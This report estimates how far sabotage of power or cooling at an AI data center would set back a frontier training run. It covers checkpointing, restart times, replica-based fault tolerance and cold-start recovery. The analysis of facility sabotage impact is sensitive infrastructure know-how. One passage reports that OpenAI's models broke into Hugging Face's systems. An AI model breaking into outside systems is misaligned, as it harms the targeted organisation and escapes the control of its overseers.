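# How far facility sabotage sets back a frontier training run

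## Training runs and what happens when one stops

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. Tens of thousands of specialized chips work together for weeks or months, gradually adjusting a neural network's numerical weights. These chips, called accelerators, are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google uses its own tensor processing units (TPUs). They need constant power and cooling, so sabotage that cut off either would stop the run. The computing time and calendar time lost would depend on how recently the developer saved the work, how long repairs take and how much hardware survives. It is harder to judge whether that loss would matter to a company or state with rivals close behind.

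OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a single site and described the run as its largest ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Meta has published more detail about a cluster of similar size. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster holds 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs in five buildings and draws up to 150 megawatts.

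### Working in lockstep

In each training step, every accelerator processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The accelerators then combine their results over a fast network and all apply the same update. None can start the next step until the results are combined, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. This is called synchronous training, and it causes abrupt swings in power use. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a study of these swings, a large cluster can shed 80 to 95 percent of its load within a fraction of a second when a step ends and the chips wait for one another.

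The arrangement is efficient while everything works, but one failed accelerator halts all the others. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, which contains the model's weights, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and the position in the training data. Such halts are routine. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the mean time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, puts it at 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000. Recovery took up to 10 of those minutes, leaving as few as 8 for new progress, so the effective training time (the share of elapsed time in which the run moves forward) was about 44 percent.

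Meta addressed this by dividing the cluster into replicas, groups of several thousand GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model and train on their own share of the data. When a GPU fails, its replica drops out and the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the estimated effective training time to 80 percent. Replicas help against a facility fault only if the fault leaves some of them running. Meta keeps each replica inside one building, so losing one building would in principle leave the replicas in the others running. But Salpekar and colleagues designed the system to handle a failed GPU or server, and losing many replicas at once is much harder to handle.

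All this describes pretraining, the first and more uniform stage, in which a language model learns to predict text by training on trillions of words and word fragments. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, describe the task environments for this stage as central to how frontier laboratories now train models.

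A fault affects reinforcement learning somewhat differently from pretraining. Some machines generate attempts, known as rollouts, while others, the trainers, update the weights. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2025) notes that this stage can last weeks or months and that a single step can take minutes or hours, compared with seconds in pretraining. In many current systems, the failure of one critical machine restarts the whole task. The paper's system restarts only the failed part, so rollouts can continue while a trainer recovers. On 256 GPUs, with frequent artificial failures, it kept effective training time above 80 percent, compared with 60 percent for a system that restarted everything. The test was small, and a blackout across a cluster would stop both rollouts and trainers. But the machines are less tightly coupled than in pretraining,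 so part of the work could more easily continue at another site.

### How long a run lasts

Most public figures on run length come from Epoch AI, which keeps a table of training times by model. It lists 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023), 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (2024) and 90 for xAI's Grok 3 (2025). The newest entry dates from July 2025, so the table includes none of the leading models of 2026.

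Estimating the length of current runs requires extrapolation. In a separate analysis of 38 large language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier models grew about 1.4-fold a year. Applied to Grok 3's 90 days, that rate would give roughly five months for a model finished in the autumn of 2026. There is some reason to doubt this estimate, because the four models above show no growth between 2023 and early 2025. Most of the increase came before then, since GPT-3 took only 15 days to train in 2020.

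Economics also limits the length of a run, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that past a certain length a developer would do better to start later with better tools. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months and expects the trend toward longer runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Three to nine months is therefore a reasonable range for a frontier run today. A round figure of 100 days simplifies the arithmetic but is probably too short, which makes any given delay look larger as a share of the run.

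### What the facility supplies

Electricity normally comes from the grid and passes through switchboards and panels before it reaches the racks that hold the accelerators. A conventional data center adds batteries, which supply power briefly, and generators, which take over if the grid stays down. Some new AI sites omit both for their GPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a design that relies on a dependable grid connection and targets 99.99 percent availability, or under an hour of interruption a year. Omitting backup power to save money makes more sense for training than for a hospital's records, because a training job can resume from a checkpoint.

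Cooling matters as much as power because the chips are so densely packed. A single GB200 can draw up to 1.2 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater, and Ardestani and colleagues write that this makes liquid cooling necessary. In Microsoft's design, one rack produces about 140 kilowatts of heat. A closed loop carries liquid past metal plates on the chips to a chiller plant, which releases the heat outdoors. Other sites use liquid only at the rack and release the heat into the building's air. The pumps, fans and chillers run on electricity, so a long power failure usually stops the cooling too.

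A loss of power stops synchronous training at once, because accelerators hold the working copy of the model in memory that loses its contents without power. A loss of cooling can take slightly longer to stop it. Chips that overheat slow down to protect themselves and then shut off. In a fully synchronous run, the slowest chip limits the speed of all the others, and the first to shut off halts the job, even if most of the cluster is still cool.

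Faults of this kind are rare in ordinary operation. Salpekar and colleagues logged 678 unexpected interruptions in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Cooling caused 2 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 155. Everyday failures are therefore good evidence of how quickly engineers can restart a job, but a poor guide to how long they would need to get a building working again.

### Counting the loss

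One formula covers the computing time that a stop destroys:

**Compute-time lost = N × (A + D + R) + M**

The result is the total number of accelerator-hours that produced no lasting progress because of the stop. One accelerator-hour is one chip working for one hour.

- **N** is the number of accelerators that the stop affects. In a fully synchronous run this is the whole cluster; in a run with independent replicas it may be fewer.
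- **A** is the age of the last usable checkpoint at the moment of the stop. Training done since then is lost work, and the run has to repeat it. A checkpoint is usable here only if it is complete, undamaged and persistent, meaning that it sits on storage that survives a loss of power. This term usually comes to minutes: Meta's system writes a persistent checkpoint every 100 steps, and at about 20 seconds a step that is every 33 minutes or so.
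- **D** is the outage, the period in which the facility cannot supply power or cooling to the cluster. It has by far the widest range, from minutes, if a breaker needs resetting, to months, if large equipment needs replacing.
- **R** is the restart time, from the return of power and cooling to the first normal training step. Minutes or hours are the right unit.
- **M** is the shortage afterwards, the accelerator-hours missing because some chips no longer work and the spare pool, the stock of working units kept ready as replacements, cannot cover them. If 1,000 accelerators are absent for 1,000 hours, M is one million. Replacement hardware can take weeks or months to arrive, so a modest number of damaged chips may add up to a good deal.

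A and R have been measured, though mostly on much smaller systems and in milder events. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzed a run on 504 GPUs and found, from only ten failures, a mean of 0.98 hours lost per failure and 33 minutes to reload the job. Engineers in that run and in Meta's did not have to restart a cluster that had lost power and cooling, which presumably takes longer. Even if it takes ten times as long, A and R together come to well under a day, so the setback from an outage longer than a few days depends mainly on D and M.

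The formula assumes that a stopped accelerator does no other useful work. This is true of a chip without power, but the formula overstates the loss when part of the cluster stays online and the developer can use it for other work.

### Compute-time, calendar delay and lead

Compute-time lost is easily confused with calendar delay and lead. Calendar delay is how many days later the run finishes because of the stop. Lead is the time a rival would need to match the leading developer's present capability, and the strategic question is how much of it the stop removes.

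Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 accelerators for 100 days, or 240 million accelerator-hours. On day 60 the cooling fails and stays off for ten days. The last checkpoint is half an hour old and the restart takes an hour and a half, so the stoppage loses 100,000 × 242 hours, or 24.2 million accelerator-hours. The heat also ruins 2,000 more accelerators than the spare pool can replace, and new ones take 30 days to arrive, which adds 1.4 million. The total loss is 25.6 million accelerator-hours, almost 11 percent of the run.

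If the developer waits and resumes on the same machines, the run finishes almost 11 days late, and the first two quantities roughly agree. They differ if the developer does anything else. If it moves the run to a second cluster of equal size within three days, the delay falls to about three days, but the first cluster has still lost ten days and the research that occupied the second has to wait. The developer could also end the run on the planned date, with 11 percent less training and a slightly weaker model.

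How much a delay matters to a developer's lead depends on how far behind its closest rival is. An 11-day delay reduces a four-month lead to a little over three and a half months, a change few people outside the two companies would notice, but it uses up most of a two-week lead. There is also a gap between the end of training and a model's first effect on the world. Epoch AI observes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement, so a developer in a hurry could recover some of the lost days in that period, perhaps at the expense of testing.

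A developer can continue other work while a training run is paused. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold at that point, but smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Sixteen days later the company released GPT-6 Astra. The comparison with sabotage is imperfect because OpenAI chose to pause and could still use its chips for other jobs.

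Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. At OpenAI's share, losing 11 percent of the year's final training would waste about 1 percent of the year's spending on research computing. The developer would keep what it learned from its experiments, and that knowledge probably makes up much of its lead. However, the estimates are in dollars and are not broken down by site. If a company runs its experiments in the same buildings as its largest training job, an outage there would stop both.

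## Work lost since the last checkpoint

The first loss in the formula for compute-time lost is A, the work done since the last usable checkpoint. For large runs, A is usually less than an hour, even after a site-wide blackout, as long as a complete persistent checkpoint exists. That condition matters because most recent research on fault tolerance deals with single-server failures, and many of the fastest methods hold their copies in memory, which a blackout would erase.

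### What a checkpoint holds and how servers write it

Optimizer state takes up most of a checkpoint. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count 14 bytes for each of a model's parameters (its individual weights) in a typical setup. Two bytes hold the weight in the low-precision form that accelerators use for most arithmetic. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running statistics that the optimizer uses to calculate how much to change it. A model with 102 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4 terabytes. *From Detection to Recovery*, the study of a 504-GPU cluster, measured a similar amount, about 1.3 terabytes per save, for a model that size. At 14 bytes per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters, like one that Salpekar and colleagues describe at Meta, would need 28 terabytes.

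The run's position in the training data takes very little storage, but without it the resumed run would skip some data or train on it twice. Meta's system saves the position after every step, far more often than it saves the weights and optimizer state. Each accelerator saves its own part of the model, so a checkpoint is complete only when every part has reached storage.

The simplest method is a blocking save, in which training pauses while the accelerators copy their state out and the servers write it to storage. Most large runs now save in the background. The accelerators copy their state to the server's ordinary memory and resume training while the server writes that copy to storage. This is faster but still slows training, because the copying competes with training and each write has to finish before the next can begin. In *CHECKMATE*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried saving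 after every 1.77-second step on four servers. Blocking saves slowed training 9.5-fold and background saves 8.45-fold. When the servers divided the writing among themselves, the slowdown was still 3.5-fold. Few developers would accept that, so they save at intervals.

If the power fails while the servers are still saving a checkpoint in the background, the unfinished checkpoint is useless and the run has to restart from the previous one. The most a run can lose is therefore one checkpoint interval plus the time needed to write a checkpoint.

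### Which copies survive a blackout

Han and colleagues sort failures by how much of the system they disable. If a program crashes, the server's memory is intact and the program can reload from there. If a server fails, its memory is lost, but a copy in a neighboring server survives. A power or cooling fault in a rack erases both the memory and the copy, because their system keeps the copy in the same rack so that copying is fast. The program must then reload from remote storage. The table below extends this scheme to a power loss across a whole site.

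| Where the copy is | Program crash | Server failure | Rack loses power | Site loses power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or host memory, same server | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Host memory, another server in the rack | Survives | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Host memory, another rack | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Local disk | Survives | May be unreadable | Unreadable until power returns | Unreadable until power returns |
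| Remote storage, same site | Survives | Survives | Survives | Unreadable until power returns |
| Remote storage, another site | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

If each server stores only its own part of a checkpoint on its local disk, destroying one server can leave the whole checkpoint incomplete.

The fastest systems are in the upper rows. In *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), every server sends its optimizer state to a neighbor after each step, so at most one step has to be repeated after a failure. In tests on up to 512 GPUs, a spare server took over in about 40 seconds. Xie and colleagues calculate that if servers fail independently, a run of 100,000 steps has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of losing both copies of any part of that state. But a failed switch or power unit can take down many servers together. Even with the two copies in separate racks, if each rack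 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given step, the risk rises to about 13 percent over the run. A third copy in another rack brings it back to roughly 1 in 80,000. If every rack on the site loses power at once, all the copies in memory are lost, however many there are.

Other designs have similar limits. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the working model in accelerator memory after the training program crashes, and a standby program picks it up. This avoids reloading a checkpoint and repeating work. The comparison system in its tests, which kept checkpoints in memory, took 88 seconds to recover, 53 of them spent on repeated computation. Leto works only if the hardware can continue without a reset or repair, and otherwise relies on ordinary checkpoints. Checkmate, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, keeps an up-to-date copy of the model on separate servers attached to the training network,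 but a blackout at the site would presumably stop those servers too.

A cooling failure may erase less work than a power failure because it stops the chips less abruptly. The 504-GPU cluster needed only about 18 to 32 seconds to save a checkpoint, so an operator with a minute or two of warning could save a final one and lose almost nothing. At sites with batteries, a minute of power for the accelerators and storage would make this possible in a blackout too.

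### How often a run should save

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Young published a formula for the best compromise in 1974, and Daly refined it in 2006. It uses three quantities:

- **τ** is the time between saves.
- **δ** is the time for which each save holds up training.
- **M** is the mean time between failures. (In the formula for compute-time lost, the same letter stands for the shortage of chips after a stop.)

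The share of time that goes to saving is δ/τ. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so it wastes τ/2, and this happens once every M. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) points out that the average is half an interval whatever the statistical pattern of the failures. Adding the two gives the share of time wasted:

**Cost = δ/τ + τ/(2M)**

As τ grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where −δ/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0. Solving for τ gives the Young-Daly interval:

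**τ ≈ √(2δM)**

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. If each save held up training for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves would have been about 14 minutes, and an average failure would have erased 7 minutes of work. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two Meta clusters, assumes that a save takes five minutes, which would lengthen the best interval to 43 minutes.

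Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. With a 10-second save, the same calculation gives a checkpoint interval of about 2.5 minutes and an average loss of about 75 seconds. Larger clusters fail more often, so they should save more often, which reduces the time lost at each stop.

A larger cluster can lose less time per stop without losing fewer accelerator-hours. Seven minutes on 16,384 GPUs and 75 seconds on 100,000 are both about 2,000 accelerator-hours. If the save time stayed the same, a cluster four times as large would have four times as many failures and should halve its checkpoint interval. Each stop would then waste half as much time but twice as many accelerator-hours.

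The formula is less reliable when restarting takes up much of the time between failures, as it does at 100,000 GPUs without independent replicas. *SPARe* gives a version for that situation, credited to Saxena and colleagues. With a 10-minute restart, this version gives a best interval of 3.2 minutes instead of 2.5, a difference too small to matter for sabotage.

### What runs lose in practice

Developers save checkpoints less often than the formula suggests. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 minutes or 100 steps as typical intervals for saves to remote storage. The next table compares one case based on measured stops, in the first row, with two that assume a stop at a random moment.

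| Run | Accelerators in training | Time between saves | Average work lost | Accelerator-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 504-GPU cluster | 480 | 1.4 to 3.3 hours | 59 minutes | 470 |
| Llama 3, if saves were 30 minutes apart | 16,384 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 4,096 |
| Meta's system at 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 33 minutes | 17 minutes | 28,000 |

The figure for the 504-GPU cluster is an average over 23 runs that ended abnormally, a wider group than the ten GPU failures the study analyzed in detail. It includes both deliberate stops, which operators often made just after a save, losing only 3 to 6 minutes of work, and unexpected failures, some of which lost two or three hours. For an unplanned stop, half the usual interval between saves is probably a better estimate of the loss. In the longest phase of training, when saves came every 2.2 hours, that would be 1.1 hours.

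The operators of this cluster had good reason to save checkpoints more often. It ran for 56 hours on average between abnormal endings, and the optimal interval between checkpoints in its longest phase, by the Young-Daly formula, was 45 minutes. In the last phase the operators cut the interval to 82 minutes, still above the optimum of 58. The time spent on saving and lost work together fell to 1.8 percent of training time, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.7 percent.

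Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that Llama 3's training run lost 4,096 GPU-hours per failure, assuming 30-minute saves because Meta had used that interval in earlier work. Over 419 failures, the loss would total 1.7 million GPU-hours, worth about $15 million at cloud prices. A facility stop is a single event, so the developer would lose only about 4,096 GPU-hours.

At 100,000 GPUs, Meta keeps persistent checkpoints for restarting the whole system. After an ordinary failure, the affected replica instead copies the current model from a healthy one and repeats very little work. Meta can therefore space its persistent checkpoints 13 times as far apart as the Young-Daly interval, even though ordinary failures are so frequent that a run relying on those checkpoints alone would seldom reach the next one.

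The relevant M for Meta's persistent checkpoints is therefore the time between events that stop every replica. With a save time of 10 to 30 seconds, the 33-minute interval would be ideal if such events came every 19 to 56 hours. Operators have less reason to write persistent checkpoints often when their system copes well with single faults, so a site-wide stop destroys more work. Fast saving could remove this problem. Wan and colleagues save after every step with less than 0.9 percent overhead, but they spread the backups across machines in the cluster and avoid remote storage, so it is unclear how many copies would survive a blackout.

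Even so, the amounts are small. Seventeen minutes is about 0.01 percent of a 100-day run.

### When the loss is larger

In the worst case, a stop comes just before a checkpoint is complete, and the run loses a full interval of work instead of half. At Meta's settings, that is 33 minutes, or 56,000 accelerator-hours, plus the time it takes to write the checkpoint.

Silent data corruption, a hardware fault that produces wrong numbers without any error message, can set a run back further than its last checkpoint. Wan and colleagues point out that a wrong value from one machine can spread to all the others when they combine their results. The next checkpoint then saves the damage. When engineers notice, they may have to go back past several corrupted checkpoints to the last good one.

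Silent corruption and invalid numerical results are uncommon but hard to trace. They were involved in 37 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues recorded on 32,000 GPUs. The team traced all 37 to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find faulty machines.

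Early detection keeps the damage small. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found, in experiments with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, that repeating the most recent step was enough if a detector caught the problem at once. But detectors miss many faults. The *TrainSDC* (2026) detector caught 71 percent of deliberately inserted faults in one small model and 63 percent in another, and only about 42 percent of the smallest faults. Many of the faults it missed may have been harmless. Saving more often helps little when a fault goes undetected, because the extra checkpoints may all contain the same error. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) shows that slow detection lengthens the best interval between saves.

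If a run on 100,000 accelerators had to go back three days, it would lose 7.2 million accelerator-hours, about 250 times the average loss at Meta's save interval. It could go back that far only if the developer had kept checkpoints that old. The 504-GPU cluster seems to have kept most of its checkpoints, since its storage grew by about 510 terabytes over 55 days in which it made 523 saves. A power cut does not normally alter stored files, so corruption is mostly a separate risk. Sabotage could plausibly lead to corruption if chips overheated and went back into service with subtle faults, but none of these studies tested this. A developer could reduce the risk by testing the chips before resuming the run.

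The worst case is a run whose only checkpoints are in the damaged building. *All is Not Lost* (2025) notes that checkpoint storage must be persistent and stay reachable throughout training. In this literature, "remote" storage usually means storage outside the training servers, which could still be in the next room. If a blackout only cuts power to the storage, the checkpoints are safe, but the developer cannot move the run elsewhere until power returns. If a fire destroys the storage on day 60 of a 100-day run with 100,000 accelerators, the developer loses all 60 days of work, or 144 million accelerator-hours.

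This loss is also the easiest to prevent. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, a 28-terabyte checkpoint takes about 37 minutes to reach another site. A developer could send one every hour and never lose much more than an hour and a half of work, even if it lost the building. Given the cost of a frontier run, leading developers very likely keep a copy elsewhere.

### What reinforcement learning has to save

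A reinforcement learning run needs more than the weights and optimizer state. A model that learns to repair software, for example, works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it edits files, installs packages and runs programs. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfinished attempt as having three parts: the text the model has read and written so far, the files in the sandbox and the programs running there. All three have to come from the same moment.

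Ordinary tools capture only some of this. A log of the text leaves out the sandbox, and a code repository leaves out installed packages and running programs. If the parts do not match, the model may also learn the wrong behavior. In one test, Zhou and colleagues caused a memory failure in the sandbox, and the model treated the error message as part of the problem. Their system saves the sandbox while the model is generating its next response, before the sandbox has a new action to carry out. This made recovery from sandbox failures 1.5 to 3.5 times faster than with the comparison method.

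After a blackout, a developer could discard the unfinished attempts and start them again. The median attempt took just under eight minutes in tests by Zhou and colleagues. The loss then depends on whether the developer saved the weights after the previous step, as Chen and colleagues recommend doing every time. If it did not, the trainer restarts with older weights that no longer match the ones that generated the latest attempts, so the run has to return to the last save and regenerate everything since. With 30-minute steps on 100,000 accelerators, a run that saved after every step would lose at most about 50,000 accelerator-hours, close to the worst case for pretraining at Meta's settings. A run that saved every ten steps could lose ten times as much.

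## Restarting a stopped cluster

A developer with a usable checkpoint still needs a working cluster to load it onto. After an ordinary failure, in which the building never loses power or cooling, the restart time (R in the formula for compute-time lost) is about 10 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, according to Meta's tests. After a site-wide stop, 4 to 24 hours is more realistic, because engineers first have to bring back the storage, the network and every server. This range is an estimate based mainly on supercomputing centers.

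### An ordinary restart, step by step

A restart begins with finding healthy servers. One failed GPU stops all the others, so it is not obvious which one failed. Meta's diagnostic tool collects communication records from every GPU and works out which one the rest are waiting for. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on about 1,500 deliberate failures, and it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. The job then needs a replacement server. Getting one can take up to five minutes if the job releases all its GPUs and requests a new set from Meta's scheduling system. Keeping a few servers on standby makes this much quicker.

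Next, the servers start the training software. In *BootSeer*, Li, Zhi and colleagues (2025) studied this stage at ByteDance, where each server downloads a software package of 25 to 40 gigabytes, installs whatever the package lacks and checks its health. Loading the package usually takes 20 to 40 seconds, and the remaining steps take 100 to 300. Every server must wait for the slowest one to finish. In one job on 1,440 servers, most finished installing within 60 seconds, but a few took as long as 92.

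The GPUs then rebuild their network connections. At Meta this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Six times as many GPUs took roughly twelve times as long, even though Meta had modified its software to speed up the process. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to standard training software, which exchanges addresses largely one at a time. Each GPU also belongs to several communication groups, and setting up a group means waiting for all the GPUs.

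Loading the checkpoint comes next. At Meta, this and the other loading work took about the same time at every cluster size, but it can vary a good deal between models. Li and colleagues give timings for two ByteDance jobs, which exclude downloading and installing the software:

| Step | Language model, 1,440 servers | Multimodal model, 384 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the processes | 21 s | 10 s |
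| Set up the model and connections | 41 s | 22 s |
| Load the checkpoint | 3 min 13 s | 10 min 12 s |
| Prepare the training data | 18.5 s | 5 min 17 s |
| Total | 4 min 34 s | 16 min 1 s |

The smaller cluster took more than three times as long, mainly because the second model had a much larger checkpoint and more complicated data.

Finally, the first training step after a restart is slow. At Meta it takes around 200 seconds, compared with about 20 for a normal step, because the software has to fetch the coming batches of data, compile code for the GPUs and prepare to save checkpoints. At 98,000 GPUs, the connections and the first step together take up about two-thirds of a 10-minute restart. These figures are approximate, since tests of this size are too expensive to repeat often. For a cluster of a few thousand GPUs, *MoFa* (2025) gives an average of 307 seconds to restart a whole job,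 or 141 seconds if only some processes have crashed.

Preparation can shorten a restart considerably. Zhao and colleagues' system, FFTrainer, recovered training on 128 GPUs in 29 seconds, compared with 994 for an earlier system. The earlier system spent 813 seconds creating software environments and installing programs, which FFTrainer cut to 7 by putting all the software on the servers in advance. It also loads the model while the network connections are still forming. A blackout would erase FFTrainer's latest copies of the training state, because they sit in the memory of neighboring servers, but not software stored on a server's disk.

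### Why ten minutes matters in daily operation

A 10-minute restart is a small cost if it happens once. On 100,000 GPUs it comes to about 17,000 accelerator-hours, less than the average loss of work at Meta's save interval. It becomes a serious problem when failures come every 18 minutes, as Salpekar and colleagues expect at this size:

**Effective training time = (18 − 10) / 18 = 44 percent**

This figure counts only the time spent stopped. After each failure, the job also has to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint. That takes about 75 seconds per failure at the best save interval, and including it would lower the figure to about 38 percent.

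The result depends heavily on the failure rate, and 18 minutes between failures may be pessimistic. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would fail about once every 50 minutes, and effective training time would be 80 percent without any new method. *SPARe*, extrapolating from Llama 3, puts the interval at 30 minutes for 96,000 GPUs, which would give 67 percent. But newer, larger clusters may be less reliable than Meta's.

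### Training around a failed replica

Meta calls its system of independent replicas fault-tolerant hybrid-shared data parallelism (FT-HSDP). In the full-scale test, Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 each, across four buildings. At the end of each step, the replicas combined their gradients, the calculated changes to the model's weights.

If a GPU fails, its replica stops responding. The other replicas wait 60 seconds, then drop it from the gradient exchange and reconnect without it. Any replica that had already received all the gradients can move on, and the rest repeat the step or catch up later. This is possible because CPUs control the exchange and can add or remove replicas, while the GPUs handle the data. The standard communication software would have to restart everything to add or remove one.

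Meanwhile, the failed replica restarts on a replacement server and checks which step the others have reached. Suppose they are about to train step 100. While they train, the returning replica copies the model as it stood after step 99 from a healthy replica. At the end of step 100, it contributes a gradient of zero, because it has not trained on any data, and receives the combined gradients of the others. All 12 replicas now have the same model and begin step 101 together.

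When the team deliberately stopped one replica, the rest took about three minutes to resume. Half of that time came from a software bug and a system that smooths swings in power use, both of which the engineers believe they have since fixed. The replica's return held up training for another 100 seconds. Meta therefore seems to be assuming that the fixes work when it puts the whole process at three minutes, although the team had yet to repeat the test at full size.

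On that assumption, each 18-minute cycle has 3 minutes of standstill, 7 minutes with 11 of the 12 replicas and 8 minutes with all of them:

**Effective training time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 percent**

With the delays actually measured, it would be about 72 percent, still far better than 44.

The same mechanism could limit the damage if one building lost power. With three replicas in each of four buildings, the other nine could continue at 75 percent of normal speed, as long as the network between them still worked. In a day-long outage, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose about 600,000 accelerator-hours, instead of the 2.4 million it would lose if the whole cluster stopped. Salpekar and colleagues also tested whether long absences harm the model. In the harshest test, three replicas at a time dropped out for 4,000 steps, or about 22 hours at Meta's normal pace, and the model's accuracy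 eventually returned to that of an undisturbed run. But the test used 256 GPUs and a far smaller model, so it is only weak evidence about a frontier run.

None of this helps if every replica stops, because a returning replica needs a healthy one to copy from. The system then has to restart from the last persistent checkpoint and rebuild all its connections at once.

SPARe has the same limit. It gives each group of GPUs copies of data assigned to other groups, so the surviving groups can take over a failed group's work. With 600 groups and 20 copies of each portion of data, it could withstand 426 failures on average before a portion had no surviving copy, although the average step would need about 2.8 times as much computing. If every copy of any portion is lost, the whole job has to restart. The simulations use a restart time of 60 minutes for 600,000 GPUs. A blackout would remove all the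 copies at once.

### What a cold start adds

Both the ten-minute restart time and SPARe's 60 minutes are for restarting a job on a cluster that otherwise works. After a site-wide stop, engineers do not have to search for one faulty server among thousands. But the standby servers have also lost power, and in many cases the storage and the machines that manage the cluster have too.

HPE's *System Power On Procedures*, written for its Cray EX supercomputers, gives the order in which the parts of a stopped system have to be restarted. Operators first switch on the cabinets' circuit breakers, wait at least 10 minutes and check the network switches for faults. They then start the storage, the management servers and the compute cabinets with their cooling units, partly in parallel. They can boot the compute servers only once the storage is available, and they let users back on after the whole system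 has passed its health checks.

A large AI site has more reason to restart slowly. Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster draws up to 150 megawatts, and reconnecting it all at once could overload equipment or disturb the local grid, so operators would probably restore power in stages. They would also need to check the coolant's flow, pressure and temperature and look for leaks before putting a full load on liquid-cooled chips. These checks could plausibly take an hour or two if the pipes are still full and clean. Refilling or flushing the system would take longer and is part of the facility repair.

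Storage can be slow to come back online because its data is spread over many servers. The software company VergeIO says its storage system stays offline until a minimum number of servers have joined, such as three of four in a small cluster. The system then checks every block of data against the copies on other servers. The company cautions that no distributed storage system can rule out corruption after a sudden power loss. Designs differ, but a similar check on a training site's much larger storage could take hours.

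The servers start fairly quickly. NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence* allows at least two minutes for a rack's management controllers to start and two more for its switches, and then includes a check of each switch. *Rev Up Compute Node Reboots*, a paper on Cray supercomputers, reports that engineers cut the average reboot time of a compute server from 35.5 minutes to 10.4. Thousands of servers can start at the same time, so most of the delay comes from those that don't start properly.

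Some of these faults arise only because the system has been off. HPE describes one in which the cluster automatically deletes a setup task after 72 hours without power, and some monitoring services then fail to start until an engineer recreates it. HPE's *Power On and Start the Management Kubernetes Cluster* tells operators to investigate if management servers do not respond within five minutes of being switched on, and to repeat the step until they do. According to an older version of that guide, servers try to connect to storage before it is ready, so operators have to make the connections by hand.

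Training software can also be slow to start, or fail to start, when every server starts at once. In one ByteDance job, more than 1,000 servers requested the same package at the same time and overloaded the system that supplied it. A download that normally took 6 seconds took up to 90 on some servers. Another job, on 2,016 GPUs, failed to start for a similar reason. Li and colleagues avoid this by saving a copy of the installed software for later restarts. Their system as a whole cut start-up time by half.

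Every server also needs testing before it rejoins the run, since an abrupt stop may leave some with faults that appear only under load. A few faulty servers can idle a large part of the cluster. If each of Meta's four buildings had exactly enough servers for three replicas, one faulty server per building would keep four of the 12 replicas from starting.

### How long a cold start takes

The best measured example comes from Cori, a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California. In October 2019 the local utility twice cut power to the area to reduce wildfire risk. Bringing everything back took six to eight hours each time, according to the trade publication DCD. About 100 people took part in the laboratory's emergency operations, roughly 20 of them on site. The second recovery was apparently no faster, although the staff said they had learned a lot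 from the first shutdown.

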